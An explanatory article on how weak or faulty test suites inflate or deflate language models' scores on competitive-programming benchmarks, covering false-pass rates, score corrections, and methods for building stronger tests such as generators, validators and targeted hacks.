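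OpenAI's next model, o3, learned during training to write brute-force solutions and check its answers against them. Its predecessor at the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 programs per subtask and relied on a clustering and selection procedure that engineers designed by hand. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 scored higher on the same problems with 1,000 programs per problem and no such procedure. But o3 was also a generally stronger model, so the result doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

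By 2026, researchers were building the technique into their systems. *CP-Agent* (2026) includes a tool that writes a brute-force solution for generating tests. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) instructs its agents to write a brute-force program, compare it with the main solution, and try larger inputs before finishing.

Asking the model to recheck a program that has passed the samples helps a little, even without new tests. Fu and colleagues' system does this and stops only after eight passing versions in a row. It solved 76%, 68% and 65% of the problems in the three sets, up to four percentage points more than picking a passing program at random. The rechecking rarely did harm. On one of the sets, about one round in 200 turned a correct program into a wrong one.

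None of these studies measures how often programs from the strongest models of late 2026 pass the sample tests but are wrong. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), describes a small test of how such models check themselves. The testers used a five-day-old Codeforces problem about a two-player game, which only one of 519 contestants had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution on its first run. It replied with a command to write a brute-force program and run it on the samples, but the testers had switched off its tools. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each returned a program in about 15 minutes.

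The testers compared both programs with their own brute-force solution on 10,000 small inputs and found no errors, but the brute-force solution could handle at most four pieces per player. On six larger inputs, they could only confirm that the two programs agreed with each other. They didn't submit either program to Codeforces.

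## How much do weak tests inflate a model's reported accuracy?

Weak tests can more than triple a poor model's score while barely changing, or even lowering, a good model's. Most benchmarks run more than the sample tests, but their larger suites still accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. The effect on a score depends on how often the suite makes each kind of error and how often the model's programs are correct.

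### Two error rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that a test suite accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. A false pass is a wrong program that the suite accepts, and a false rejection is a correct program that it rejects. Most papers call a false pass a "false positive", because they treat passing as the positive result. Some treat finding a bug as the positive result and call the same event a "false negative", so the meaning of both terms depends on the paper.

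Suppose a share *a* of a model's programs is correct. The suite accepts a share TPR of these and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so the reported accuracy is

*r* = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR).

The false-pass share is the proportion of accepted programs that are wrong, which is (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR) divided by *r*.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured a TPR of about 96% and a TNR of about 86% for the generated tests of CodeContests+ on 1,000 problems with a single right answer. The table applies these rates to 1,000 programs from each of three imaginary models.

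| True accuracy | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reported accuracy | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 133 | 18.1% | 73% |
| 40% | 384 | 84 | 46.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 864 | 14 | 87.8% | 2% |

The weak model wrote 950 wrong programs, and the 14% that passed the tests outnumber its correct ones, so they make up most of its score. The strong model wrote only 100 wrong programs, so false passes add 1.4 points to its score, while false rejections take away 3.6. The two effects cancel out for a model with a true accuracy of about 78%. So if the error rates are the same for every model, weak tests inflate the scores of weak models most, while strong models lose the most points to faulty tests that reject correct programs. The suite also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 85 points to about 70.

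### Correcting a reported score

Anyone who knows the two rates can turn the formula round and estimate the true accuracy:

*a* = (*r* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With the rates above, the correction lowers a reported accuracy of 50% to 44%.

The corrected score is accurate only if the TPR and TNR are. If the TNR were 80% instead of 86%, the reported 50% would become 39%, and if it were 95%, it would become 49%. For a reported score of 90%, the same range of TNRs hardly matters, since the corrected score stays between 92% and 93%. The TPR matters much more at that score, because raising it from 92% to 99% lowers the corrected score from 97% to 89%. A wrong rate can even produce an impossible score. With a TNR of 86%, a reported 10% would become −5%, which means that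 the suite must have caught more than 86% of that model's wrong programs.

Researchers usually measure a test suite's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong programs it rejects, on programs written by people, which contest sites have in large numbers. But models make different mistakes. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that 30.0% of the wrong programs they collected from three models were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. A suite without large inputs would therefore probably miss more of the models' errors than its TNR on human-written programs suggests.

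Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that models' errors tend to fall into the same few patterns and are less varied than people's. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed far more human errors than model errors. A correction based on human errors can therefore be too large or too small.

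Measuring the error rates on model-written programs avoids this problem. *AutoCode* (2025), a paper on a system that generates contest problems and tests, measures them on 33 programs for each of 720 problems. The generated tests accepted 1.3% of the programs that the official judge had rejected, and rejected 1.2% of those it had accepted. At these rates, a true accuracy of 5% would appear as 6.2%, and one of 90% as about 89%. But rates measured on some models' programs may not apply to a new model's.

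### Under 1%, or two thirds

Papers also divide the number of false passes by different totals, so the same errors can look very small or very large. The clearest case is APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding sites. Some of its problems have only two tests, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues worried in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) that models might pass these by luck, especially where the answer is just YES or NO.

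They therefore checked by hand what GPT-Neo, a small model of the time, had done on these problems. It had passed 12 problems with two tests, but 8 of those passes were false. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a false positive rate of under 1% because they divided the 8 false passes by 886, the number of two-test problems the model had not truly solved (890 minus the 4 it had).

Two tests were enough to reject over 99% of GPT-Neo's wrong programs, so the share of wrong programs that passed (1 − TNR) was under 1%. That is a legitimate error rate, but the relevant measure for judging a program that passed is the false-pass share (the share of passing programs that are wrong), which was 8 out of 12, or 67%. With these false passes counted, GPT-Neo appeared to solve 1.3% of the problems, but it really solved 0.4%.

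On problems with three tests, one of six passes was false, which Hendrycks and colleagues reported as 0.1%. The two groups together make up about a third of the 5,000 problems in the APPS test set. GPT-Neo passed every test on 1.12% of the whole set, or about 56 problems, so the nine false passes in these groups alone were around 16% of its total. The noise may be much smaller than in most naturally annotated datasets, as the researchers concluded, but an error of one percentage point matters a great deal when the score is about 1%.

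A year later, Li and colleagues used the number of passing programs as the denominator instead. From each of several benchmarks, they chose 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had solved and read one accepted program per problem.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | False passes | False or slow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
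| CodeContests, scraped tests only | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These shares also depend on the number of attempts. The 60% for APPS would probably have been lower with one attempt per problem and higher with a million. The samples are small too. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%.

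The fall from 62% to 4% has two causes. Li and colleagues made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions agreed on the output. They also dropped any problem that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, so some of the improvement comes from removing badly tested problems.

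The new tests did much less to reduce slow passes, which are programs that give right answers but exceed the stated limits, and are accepted because no test is large enough. Subtracting the 4% from the 46% shows that slow passes make up 42% of accepted programs. Program B, the slow solution to the largest-sum problem, would be one of them. The new tests probably missed these programs because Codeforces cuts off long inputs, so Li and colleagues had mostly short ones to alter, and changing a few characters in a short input doesn't make it long.

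### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

The most direct way to measure inflation is to rerun the same programs on the same problems with better tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* for HumanEval's 164 short Python functions. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per function from under 10 to 764.

EvalPlus had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each function, then altered them automatically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran a reference solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues had to rewrite the reference solutions first, because 18 of the originals were faulty. One that was meant to check dates rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

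One of the wrong programs was meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements and then converted them into a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed all the original tests because small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happened to come out in the right order. It failed an added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

The next table gives results for six models of the time, each with one answer per function. The counts come from the published percentages. The figures in the last two columns are probably slightly too low, because they count every program that passed the extended tests as correct.

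| Model | Solved, original tests | Solved, extended tests | False-pass share | Wrong programs that passed the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 20 of 39 |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 16 of 60 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 12% | 14 of 58 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6% | 7 of 54 |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 14% | 8 of 116 |
| GPT-Neo | 13 | 11 | 15% | 2 of 153 |

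GPT-4 lost 20 problems under the stronger tests and GPT-Neo lost two. The original tests had rejected 99% of GPT-Neo's wrong programs but only about half of GPT-4's. If they had rejected the same share for every model, GPT-Neo's score would have been the most inflated, because it wrote the most wrong programs. GPT-4 wrote fewer wrong programs, but its mistakes were subtler and harder to catch. These two effects roughly offset each other, so about one pass in seven was false for models as different as GPT-4 and StarCoder.

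The rule that weak tests inflate weak models' scores the most therefore holds only when the models' mistakes are about equally easy to detect. For the same reason, a single true negative rate (TNR) can't safely correct a whole leaderboard. Applying GPT-Neo's rate to GPT-4's score would have removed almost none of the inflation.

The largest reductions the paper reports, 19.3% to 28.9% depending on the number of attempts, are relative to the original score. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a drop of 12 percentage points, or 14% of its original score.

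Liu, Xia and colleagues also stress that the ranking changed. WizardCoder and Phind both beat ChatGPT on the extended tests, though neither had on the original tests. The evidence for this change is fairly thin. WizardCoder's lead on the extended tests is two problems out of 164. When the researchers sampled many answers instead of one, Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%, and WizardCoder was behind ChatGPT on both sets of tests.

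Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced suite averaging 16 tests per function, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. The most useful tests in the reduced suite were those that had caught wrong programs by other models. By contrast, GPT-4 scored 86.0% on 11 tests chosen to exercise every branch of the reference solution, so the choice of tests mattered much more than their number.

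### Better tests or harder problems?

Scores on contest problems also fall as a test suite grows, as they did on *OJBench*. This June 2025 benchmark has 232 problems from the ICPC and China's national olympiad, each with an average of 32 tests released by the organisers. The fall shows that even o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, wrote programs that passed some of a problem's tests but failed others.

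Scores eventually level off as tests are added, and they may do so while many wrong programs are still passing. Ma and colleagues explain this by the overlap between tests. If *n* tests have an average correlation ρ in which wrong programs they catch, they are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of catching a wrong program. A hundred independent tests would catch it 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.05, the hundred tests are worth about 17, and they catch it 58% of the time. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 20 and would catch it 64% of the time. In their experiment on problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, 100 random tests caught 83% of the wrong human programs, while 50 tests designed with the help of human solutions caught 94%.

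In Python, o4-mini solved 33% of OJBench's problems and 64% of LiveCodeBench's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% and 66%. OJBench is well tested, but its problems are also deliberately harder, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in testing.

Ma and colleagues separated the effect of weak tests from that of harder problems by changing only the tests. They took 101 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench and replaced its tests with their own. The models' average score fell by 9.56% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 45%. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, swapped places in the ranking. If this result is typical, most of the 27 to 31 points between LiveCodeBench and OJBench must come from harder problems. The replacement tests caught 93% of the wrong human programs, up from 79% with LiveCodeBench's tests, so tests that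 caught every wrong program would lower the scores further.

### False passes by difficulty

Difficulty also affects how far one can trust a pass. He and colleagues measured this while building HardTests, a collection of tests for 26,600 problems. GPT-4o wrote the material for the tests at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. It produced four kinds of input:

- ten small inputs that it wrote out itself, in imitation of the samples;
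- twenty random inputs from a generator program that it wrote;
- for problems with only a few possible answers, ten random inputs leading to each answer, which replaced the twenty general ones;
- ten inputs for each situation in which a plausible but flawed program would fail.

For the last kind, GPT-4o first described some flawed programs, such as a brute-force solution, then worked out which inputs would make them fail and wrote a generator for those inputs. A large input alone is often not enough to expose a slow program. He and colleagues give the example of a problem about a tree, which is a branching network with a single root. The program must add up the distances from every point to the root, and a slow program walks each path separately. In a typical random tree with 100,000 points, the paths have about a dozen steps, so the slow program needs only about a million steps in total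 and finishes in time. If the points form a single chain, it needs 5 billion steps.

GPT-4o also wrote a validator for each problem and, for about a quarter of them, a checker. The expected outputs came from up to eight human-written solutions. He et al. required two of these solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs and kept the inputs on which the two agreed.

To check the tests, they had two small Qwen models and GPT-4o, all from 2024, each write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. The true verdicts came from AtCoder's official tests and from Codeforces itself. The paper reports precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, so the false-pass share is the remainder. The table gives this share for the smaller Qwen model, GPT-4o, and human programs from a separate set of 800 Codeforces problems. The difficulty levels come from the Chinese judging site Luogu.

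| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 7% | 36% | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 1% | 5% | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| People | CodeContests | 6% | 13% | 27% | 43% |
| People | HardTests | 7% | 15% | 26% | 36% |

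On the easiest problems, nearly every model-written program that passed was correct, regardless of the test suite. On the hardest problems, passing the CodeContests tests was very weak evidence that the Qwen model's program was correct. For every 20 correct programs the model wrote at that level, the CodeContests tests accepted about 165 wrong ones and HardTests accepted 15. Almost half of the programs that passed HardTests were still wrong, because the model so rarely solved such problems.

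HardTests made much less difference for the human programs. At the hardest level, false passes fell only from about 12 to 10 for every 20 correct programs. He and colleagues attribute the contrast to slow programs, which are more common among the models' errors and which large tests catch well. A TNR measured only on human programs can therefore mislead, because it would make HardTests look like a small improvement.

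Most of the improvement came from the random and targeted inputs. With only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote out itself, an average of 58% of the Qwen model's accepted programs were wrong. Adding the random inputs reduced this to 35%, and adding the targeted ones reduced it to 21%. For GPT-4o's own programs, the figures were 19%, 9% and 7%.

The study also measured recall, or TPR. HardTests accepted 96% of GPT-4o's correct programs on average, while TACO, an earlier collection with tests written directly by a language model, accepted only 75%. At that rate, a model that solved every problem would score only about 75%.

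### LiveCodeBench in 2026

LiveCodeBench collects new contest problems over time so that researchers can test a model on problems published after its training. In the 131 LiveCodeBench problems used in *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), the median problem had 3 sample tests and 40 hidden ones.

The most direct evidence of false passes in LiveCodeBench dates from mid-2025. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed its hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. They don't say which models wrote the programs, or how many were rejected only for being too slow.

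Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that weak tests have inflated more recent models' scores less, though on different contest problems. With stronger tests, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's score without extended reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. About 2% of DeepSeek's passes and 7% of Qwen's were therefore false. GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3 Flash, but the two were only 0.2 points apart before and after.

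False passes can be more common outside contests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined repairs to real software by the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests.

For the strongest models on LiveCodeBench, false rejections may now matter more. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) examined failures on the benchmark's 100 newest hard problems and found two grading faults. LiveCodeBench compares a program's output with a single stored answer, but four of the problems have more than one valid answer. The grading software also mishandled a common way of reading input in Python. A program that used it to read line by line kept receiving the first line, and failed even if its algorithm was correct.

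The table gives the scores before and after both corrections, in percent. They are averages of five runs, except for Qwen3.6-35B, which had one.

| Model | Original score | Gain from fixing the input fault | Gain from accepting other right answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 80.8 |
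| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 |

As the formula predicts, the faulty stored answers lowered Claude Fable 5's score by three points and the weakest model's by one, because a model has to solve a problem before a faulty test can reject its solution. The effect of the input fault depended on coding style. Claude Fable 5 never used the affected command, while GPT-5.6-Terra lost 8.4 points to the fault, and 12.6 when several copies of the model worked together. Across the main experiment, 371 of 5,425 programs used the command, and the original grading failed 86% of them, compared with 18% of the others. So the TPR, like the TNR, can differ from model to model. Together, the corrections reduced Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6-Terra from 17.6 points to 9.6.

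Gao and colleagues re-ran only programs that LiveCodeBench had rejected, so their corrections could only raise scores, and any false passes remain in the corrected figures. At a score of 90%, however, at most one program in ten failed. With so few wrong programs, wrongly passing a moderate share of them adds little to the score.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids substitute tests by sending programs to online judges such as Codeforces, citing the difficulty of building a robust suite. Official suites also accept some faulty programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports two that received full marks on the USA Computing Olympiad's tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review from October, treats both the extended HumanEval and version 6 of LiveCodeBench as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

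Some papers still use much weaker tests. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (June 2026) runs each program on at most three sample tests and accepts it if it passes them. It also classifies failures by type and limits each test to five seconds, but program B would finish the samples within that limit and count as accepted.

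## How do evaluators obtain hidden tests or build substitutes?

Evaluators usually can't download the official tests, so they either submit programs to the judge that holds them or build their own suite. The judge's verdicts are the best available, but evaluators need the website's permission to get them and can't inspect the tests. A substitute suite can run anywhere and as often as needed, but its errors depend on how it was built.

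### Submitting programs to the real judge

A live contest is the strictest check, because the problems are new and the same judge grades the model and the human contestants. In July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the 12 finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and a program that passes only some of a problem's tests earns no points. The judge graded programs during the contest, and each wrong attempt added five minutes to an entrant's time.

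OpenAI's system solved all five problems in an AtCoder contest and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The runner-up scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that there were two problems no human finalist could solve in seven hours. The system had no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the verdicts came from AtCoder's judge.

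This result isn't a pass@1 score, because an entrant whose submission is rejected during the contest can use that information and try again. After two hours, OpenAI's system had made several attempts at the two hardest problems without solving either, and it solved the first of them after about three hours. Time only breaks ties on points, so no number of rejections could have cost it first place. The Decoder reports that an official judge graded OpenAI's submissions alongside the human ones at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. An experimental model needed nine submissions for the hardest problem there. Contests also have few problems, and five, though enough to pick a winner, are too few to measure a small difference between two models.

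*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a similar trial during IOI 2026. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27.

Most contests don't admit AI systems. AtCoder (2025) generally bans generative AI during its regular contests but allows it for practice on past problems. MikeMirzayanov announced similar limits for rated Codeforces rounds in 2024. Benchmark builders therefore usually submit programs after a contest has ended, when solutions may already be online and can end up in a model's training data.

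Yang and colleagues did this for ProBench with 790 problems from the second half of 2024, taken from Codeforces and two Chinese sites, Luogu and Nowcoder. Nine open models each wrote eight C++ programs per problem, for a total of nearly 57,000 submissions. The best model, a November 2024 preview of QwQ-32B, solved 21% of the problems in one attempt.

The judges also returned a reason for each rejection. On Codeforces, 62% of QwQ's rejected programs failed on the first test, compared with more than 90% for Mixtral-8x22B, one of the weakest models. Yang and colleagues interpret later failures as a sign of deeper reasoning. This interpretation is plausible for averages over many programs, but it has the same weakness as any count from a judge that stops at the first failure.

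*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a bot to submit programs to Codeforces for 387 of its problems, with up to eight attempts at each. About 30% of Codeforces problems have more than one right answer, and the site's checkers judged the answers to these. The site's computers also enforced the time limits, so differences between researchers' machines didn't matter.

Since people had solved the same problems on the same tests, Quan and colleagues could give each model a rating on the human scale. Under this system, a contestant with rating *rᵢ* finishes ahead of a model with rating *r* with probability

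1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *rᵢ*)/400)).

A model with a 400-point advantage therefore loses to that contestant one time in 11. Adding up every contestant's probability of beating the model gives the number expected to finish ahead of it. The model's rating is the *r* that makes this sum equal its actual place. The top model, o1-mini from 2024, reached 1,578, higher than nearly 90% of human participants.

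Quan and colleagues say their method has zero false positives. This is true only if correctness means passing the official test suite, since an incorrect program that passes on Codeforces would also pass in CodeElo.

Direct submission needs little computing power, but it makes the benchmark depend on the site's operator. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment only if the site still exists, still allows bots and hasn't changed its tests or its computers. A researcher who suspects that the site wrongly rejected a program can't inspect the test to check. Yang and colleagues state that they followed the three sites' terms of use, and admit that online judging is less convenient than running tests locally. Shi and colleagues, however, consider it impermissible to evaluate AI agents by sending generated tests to public judges, because this could slow the service for human contestants or bring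 it down.

### Altering known inputs

The easiest way to build substitute tests is to start from tests that are already public. Li and colleagues extended CodeContests by randomly altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct human solutions gave the same output, which then served as the expected answer. Nobody had to understand the problems, so the method worked for thousands of them at once.

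However, a random change can break the problem's input rules. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, in which a program must order tasks so that each comes after its prerequisites. Suppose task 1 must come before task 2, and task 2 before task 3. If a random change adds the rule that task 3 must come before task 1, no valid order exists. The problem statement rules out such inputs, so a correct program may do anything when given one.

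The agreement filter removes some of these inputs, but not all. For example, a problem might specify that a list is sorted and ask how many of its numbers are below 10. A mutation that swaps two numbers can leave the list unsorted. Programs that read the whole list still agree on the answer. A faster program that checks the middle of the list and discards half at each step may now give a different answer, although it is correct for every legal input. If none of the 30 solutions works this way, the illegal input becomes a test, and correct programs that use the faster method may fail it.

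Wang and colleagues wrote validators for the CodeContests problems, ran them on the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests, and found that only 67% were legal. Shi and colleagues later ran their own validators on the tests for 2,000 problems and found a similar share, 71%.

### Having a model write a generator and a validator

Language models can read the input rules, but a model that types out test inputs directly can produce only small ones. It can't write out a network with a million points. Wang and colleagues therefore had models write programs that produce the inputs. Their system, which they used to replace all the tests in CodeContests, works as follows:

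1. One agent reads the problem statement, lists the input rules and predicts mistakes that contestants might make.
2. It writes a generator, a program with settings for the size and type of input, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. For the largest-sum problem, one command might request 100,000 small numbers and another five negative ones.
3. A second agent writes a validator. The system runs this on the sample inputs, which are known to be legal, and returns it for revision if it rejects any of them.
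4. The validator checks every generated input. When it finds an illegal one, it reports which rule the input broke, and the first agent corrects the generator.
5. A known correct solution runs on the legal inputs to produce the expected outputs.

Another agent writes checkers for problems with several right answers. Each command can also run again with a new random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running it five times gives 98. The seeds depend only on the commands, so anyone can regenerate the same tests, which direct submission doesn't allow.

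This approach can fail if the second agent overlooks a rule. For example, if its validator doesn't check for circular prerequisites, the system will accept an impossible list of tasks. Running the validator on the samples can't reveal the omission, because the samples are legal and even a validator that is too lenient accepts them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find such omissions. The omissions seem to be rare, since Shi and colleagues' stricter validators rejected only 0.3% of the new tests.

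To check whether the tests give the right verdicts, Wang and colleagues used human submissions that already had official verdicts. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each, which gave 1.72 million submissions. Testing these on both the old and new suites took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Checking tests on this scale therefore takes a lot of computing, even when a model can write them with little.

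On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs as well as at least 90% of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues blame illegal inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers.

It's hard to see how this could happen so often if 30 correct solutions had agreed on every generated test. Illegal inputs may explain many of these rejections. After Shi and colleagues removed them, the CodeContests tests accepted 99% of correct programs on 1,000 problems with a single right answer. On 1,000 problems with several right answers, they accepted 85%, even with a proper checker. But the two teams also used different software to run the programs, so the judging set-up may have caused some of the rejections.

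The new tests gave nearly twice as many problems with both a high TPR and a high TNR as CodeContests did. CodeContests has about 101 tests per problem, but a version of the new tests with only 25 per problem still gave over 80% more such problems, so legal, well-chosen inputs mattered more than the number of tests.

Wang and colleagues also trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, one with better tests than the other, and rewarded each copy only when its program passed every test. The copy trained with the better tests scored 81.2% on LiveCodeBench's medium problems, compared with 78.6% for the other. On hard problems the scores were 34.0% and 32.9%, a small difference for a single comparison.

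### Building tests to break particular programs

For years, Codeforces contestants have written hacks, which are test inputs meant to make another contestant's program fail. They can read the faulty program first, whereas tests from a generator rely on guesses about which mistakes people will make. The Codehacks dataset of Hort and Moonen contains 288,617 successful hacks. Collecting them takes little effort, and each one defeated a program that somebody wrote.

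The collection is uneven, though, because it depends on which problems attracted hackers. It also lacks many of the longest inputs because Codeforces shortens them. Shi and colleagues point out that the public interface doesn't supply the program that each hack defeated. Hacks therefore have to be matched to programs afterwards by running the programs on them and seeing which fail.

Shi and colleagues' CodeHacker automates the search for inputs that expose incorrect programs. It targets about 6,000 programs that pass the CodeContests+ tests even though the official judge rejected them. A language model proposes inputs and revises them in up to five rounds. A hack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, a reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails on it.

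A faulty validator or checker could make an unsuccessful hack look successful, so CodeHacker tests both first. It gives the validator illegal inputs that should be rejected and unusual but legal ones that should be accepted, such as a list with a single number. It gives the checker wrong outputs that look plausible and right outputs that differ from the reference answer. Each error leads to a revision of the faulty tool.

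The model might be wrong about which outputs are right. To reduce this risk, CodeHacker uses only very small inputs for the checker's right-answer tests, makes the model derive each answer step by step, and has a second model audit the result. Human experts still had to repair the tools for just under 5% of problems, mostly hard ones where checking the input or output is itself difficult, such as confirming that a network contains a route through every point exactly once.

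CodeHacker then analyses the target program. It can run the program on small inputs to test a suspicion, and it can calculate how many steps the program would need in the worst case. Three kinds of generator turn the analysis into hacks:

- The stress generator produces inputs of the maximum size or with an extreme structure. These can expose crashes and numbers too large for their storage, like the sums in program C.
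- The language-model generator writes code for an input aimed at the specific fault. For program A, that would be a list of negative numbers.
- The anti-hash generator attacks programs that compare long strings by converting each to a short number, called a hash. It searches for two different strings with the same hash, which the program will treat as equal.

The anti-hash search can exploit the "birthday paradox". With a billion possible hashes, about 37,000 random strings give an even chance that two share the same hash. This is because 37,000 strings form nearly 700 million pairs. For some common hash formulas, CodeHacker can calculate a collision directly. Only about 0.4% of the targets used this kind of hashing, but the generator broke all of them.

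The whole system's success depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of its targets, GPT-5-Mini 51% and Gemini 3 Flash 36%. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's rate fell to 24%. Shi and colleagues conclude that writing a hack is itself a reasoning task. It often requires an input that satisfies several conditions at once, which a model is unlikely to find by guessing.

The next table gives their measurements for five suites. They removed illegal inputs before calculating the TPR and TNR, so those columns don't reflect the harm illegal inputs would do.

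| Suite | Legal tests | TPR, one right answer | TNR, one right answer | TPR, several right answers | TNR, several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker | 100% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

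Adding the hacks cut the share of wrong programs that passed from about one in seven to one in 27 on problems with a single right answer. Better validators and checkers contributed little to the TNR. On problems with several right answers, removing illegal inputs lowered it from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

The improvement may be smaller on new programs. CodeHacker built its tests to break wrong programs that CodeContests+ had missed, and those same programs seem to have counted towards the new TNR.

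The final step slightly lowered the TPR on both kinds of problem, although the paper's introduction describes it as substantially improved too. Shi and colleagues argue that the "correct" programs that now fail contain bugs the official judge missed. Some may, but wrongly rejecting correct programs would also lower the TPR. Experts inspected 600 of the hacks and found them all legal, which makes false rejections less likely but doesn't rule out errors in the reference solution or checker.

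The hacks lowered the models' scores by less than the change in TNR might suggest. If the new tests had caught the same additional share of the models' errors as of people's, the score of Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning would have fallen by about six points, but it fell by 3.5. The score of DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning would have fallen by about two points, close to the actual 1.7. The old tests may already have caught most of Qwen's mistakes, or hacks aimed at human programs may be less effective at exposing them.

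### Asking experts to complete the suite

Experts can supply tests that automatic methods miss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined generated tests with tests from experienced competitive programmers in *AetherCode*, a benchmark of problems from leading contests such as the IOI and ICPC. The finished suites gave the right verdict on every solution the researchers had collected, so the TPR and TNR were both 100%.

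This guarantees that the suite accepts every correct solution collected and catches every mistake in the collected wrong ones. The guarantee is useful, and few substitute suites offer it. Such methods take expert time, which is why Shi and colleagues consider them effective but hard to extend to large collections.

When a wrong program passes the suite, an expert can write a test that breaks it, and can continue until every collected wrong program fails. A true negative rate (TNR) of 100% then shows that the tests catch all the collected wrong programs, but it doesn't estimate how many new ones would pass.

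To estimate how often a test suite misses wrong programs, its builders would have to set some wrong programs aside and use them only after completing the suite. If the suite caught all 50 wrong programs in such a check, it could still plausibly miss up to about 6% of similar ones. With 1,000 programs, the limit would be about 0.3%. These limits may not hold for a language model's programs, because the model may make a mistake that nobody in the human collection made.

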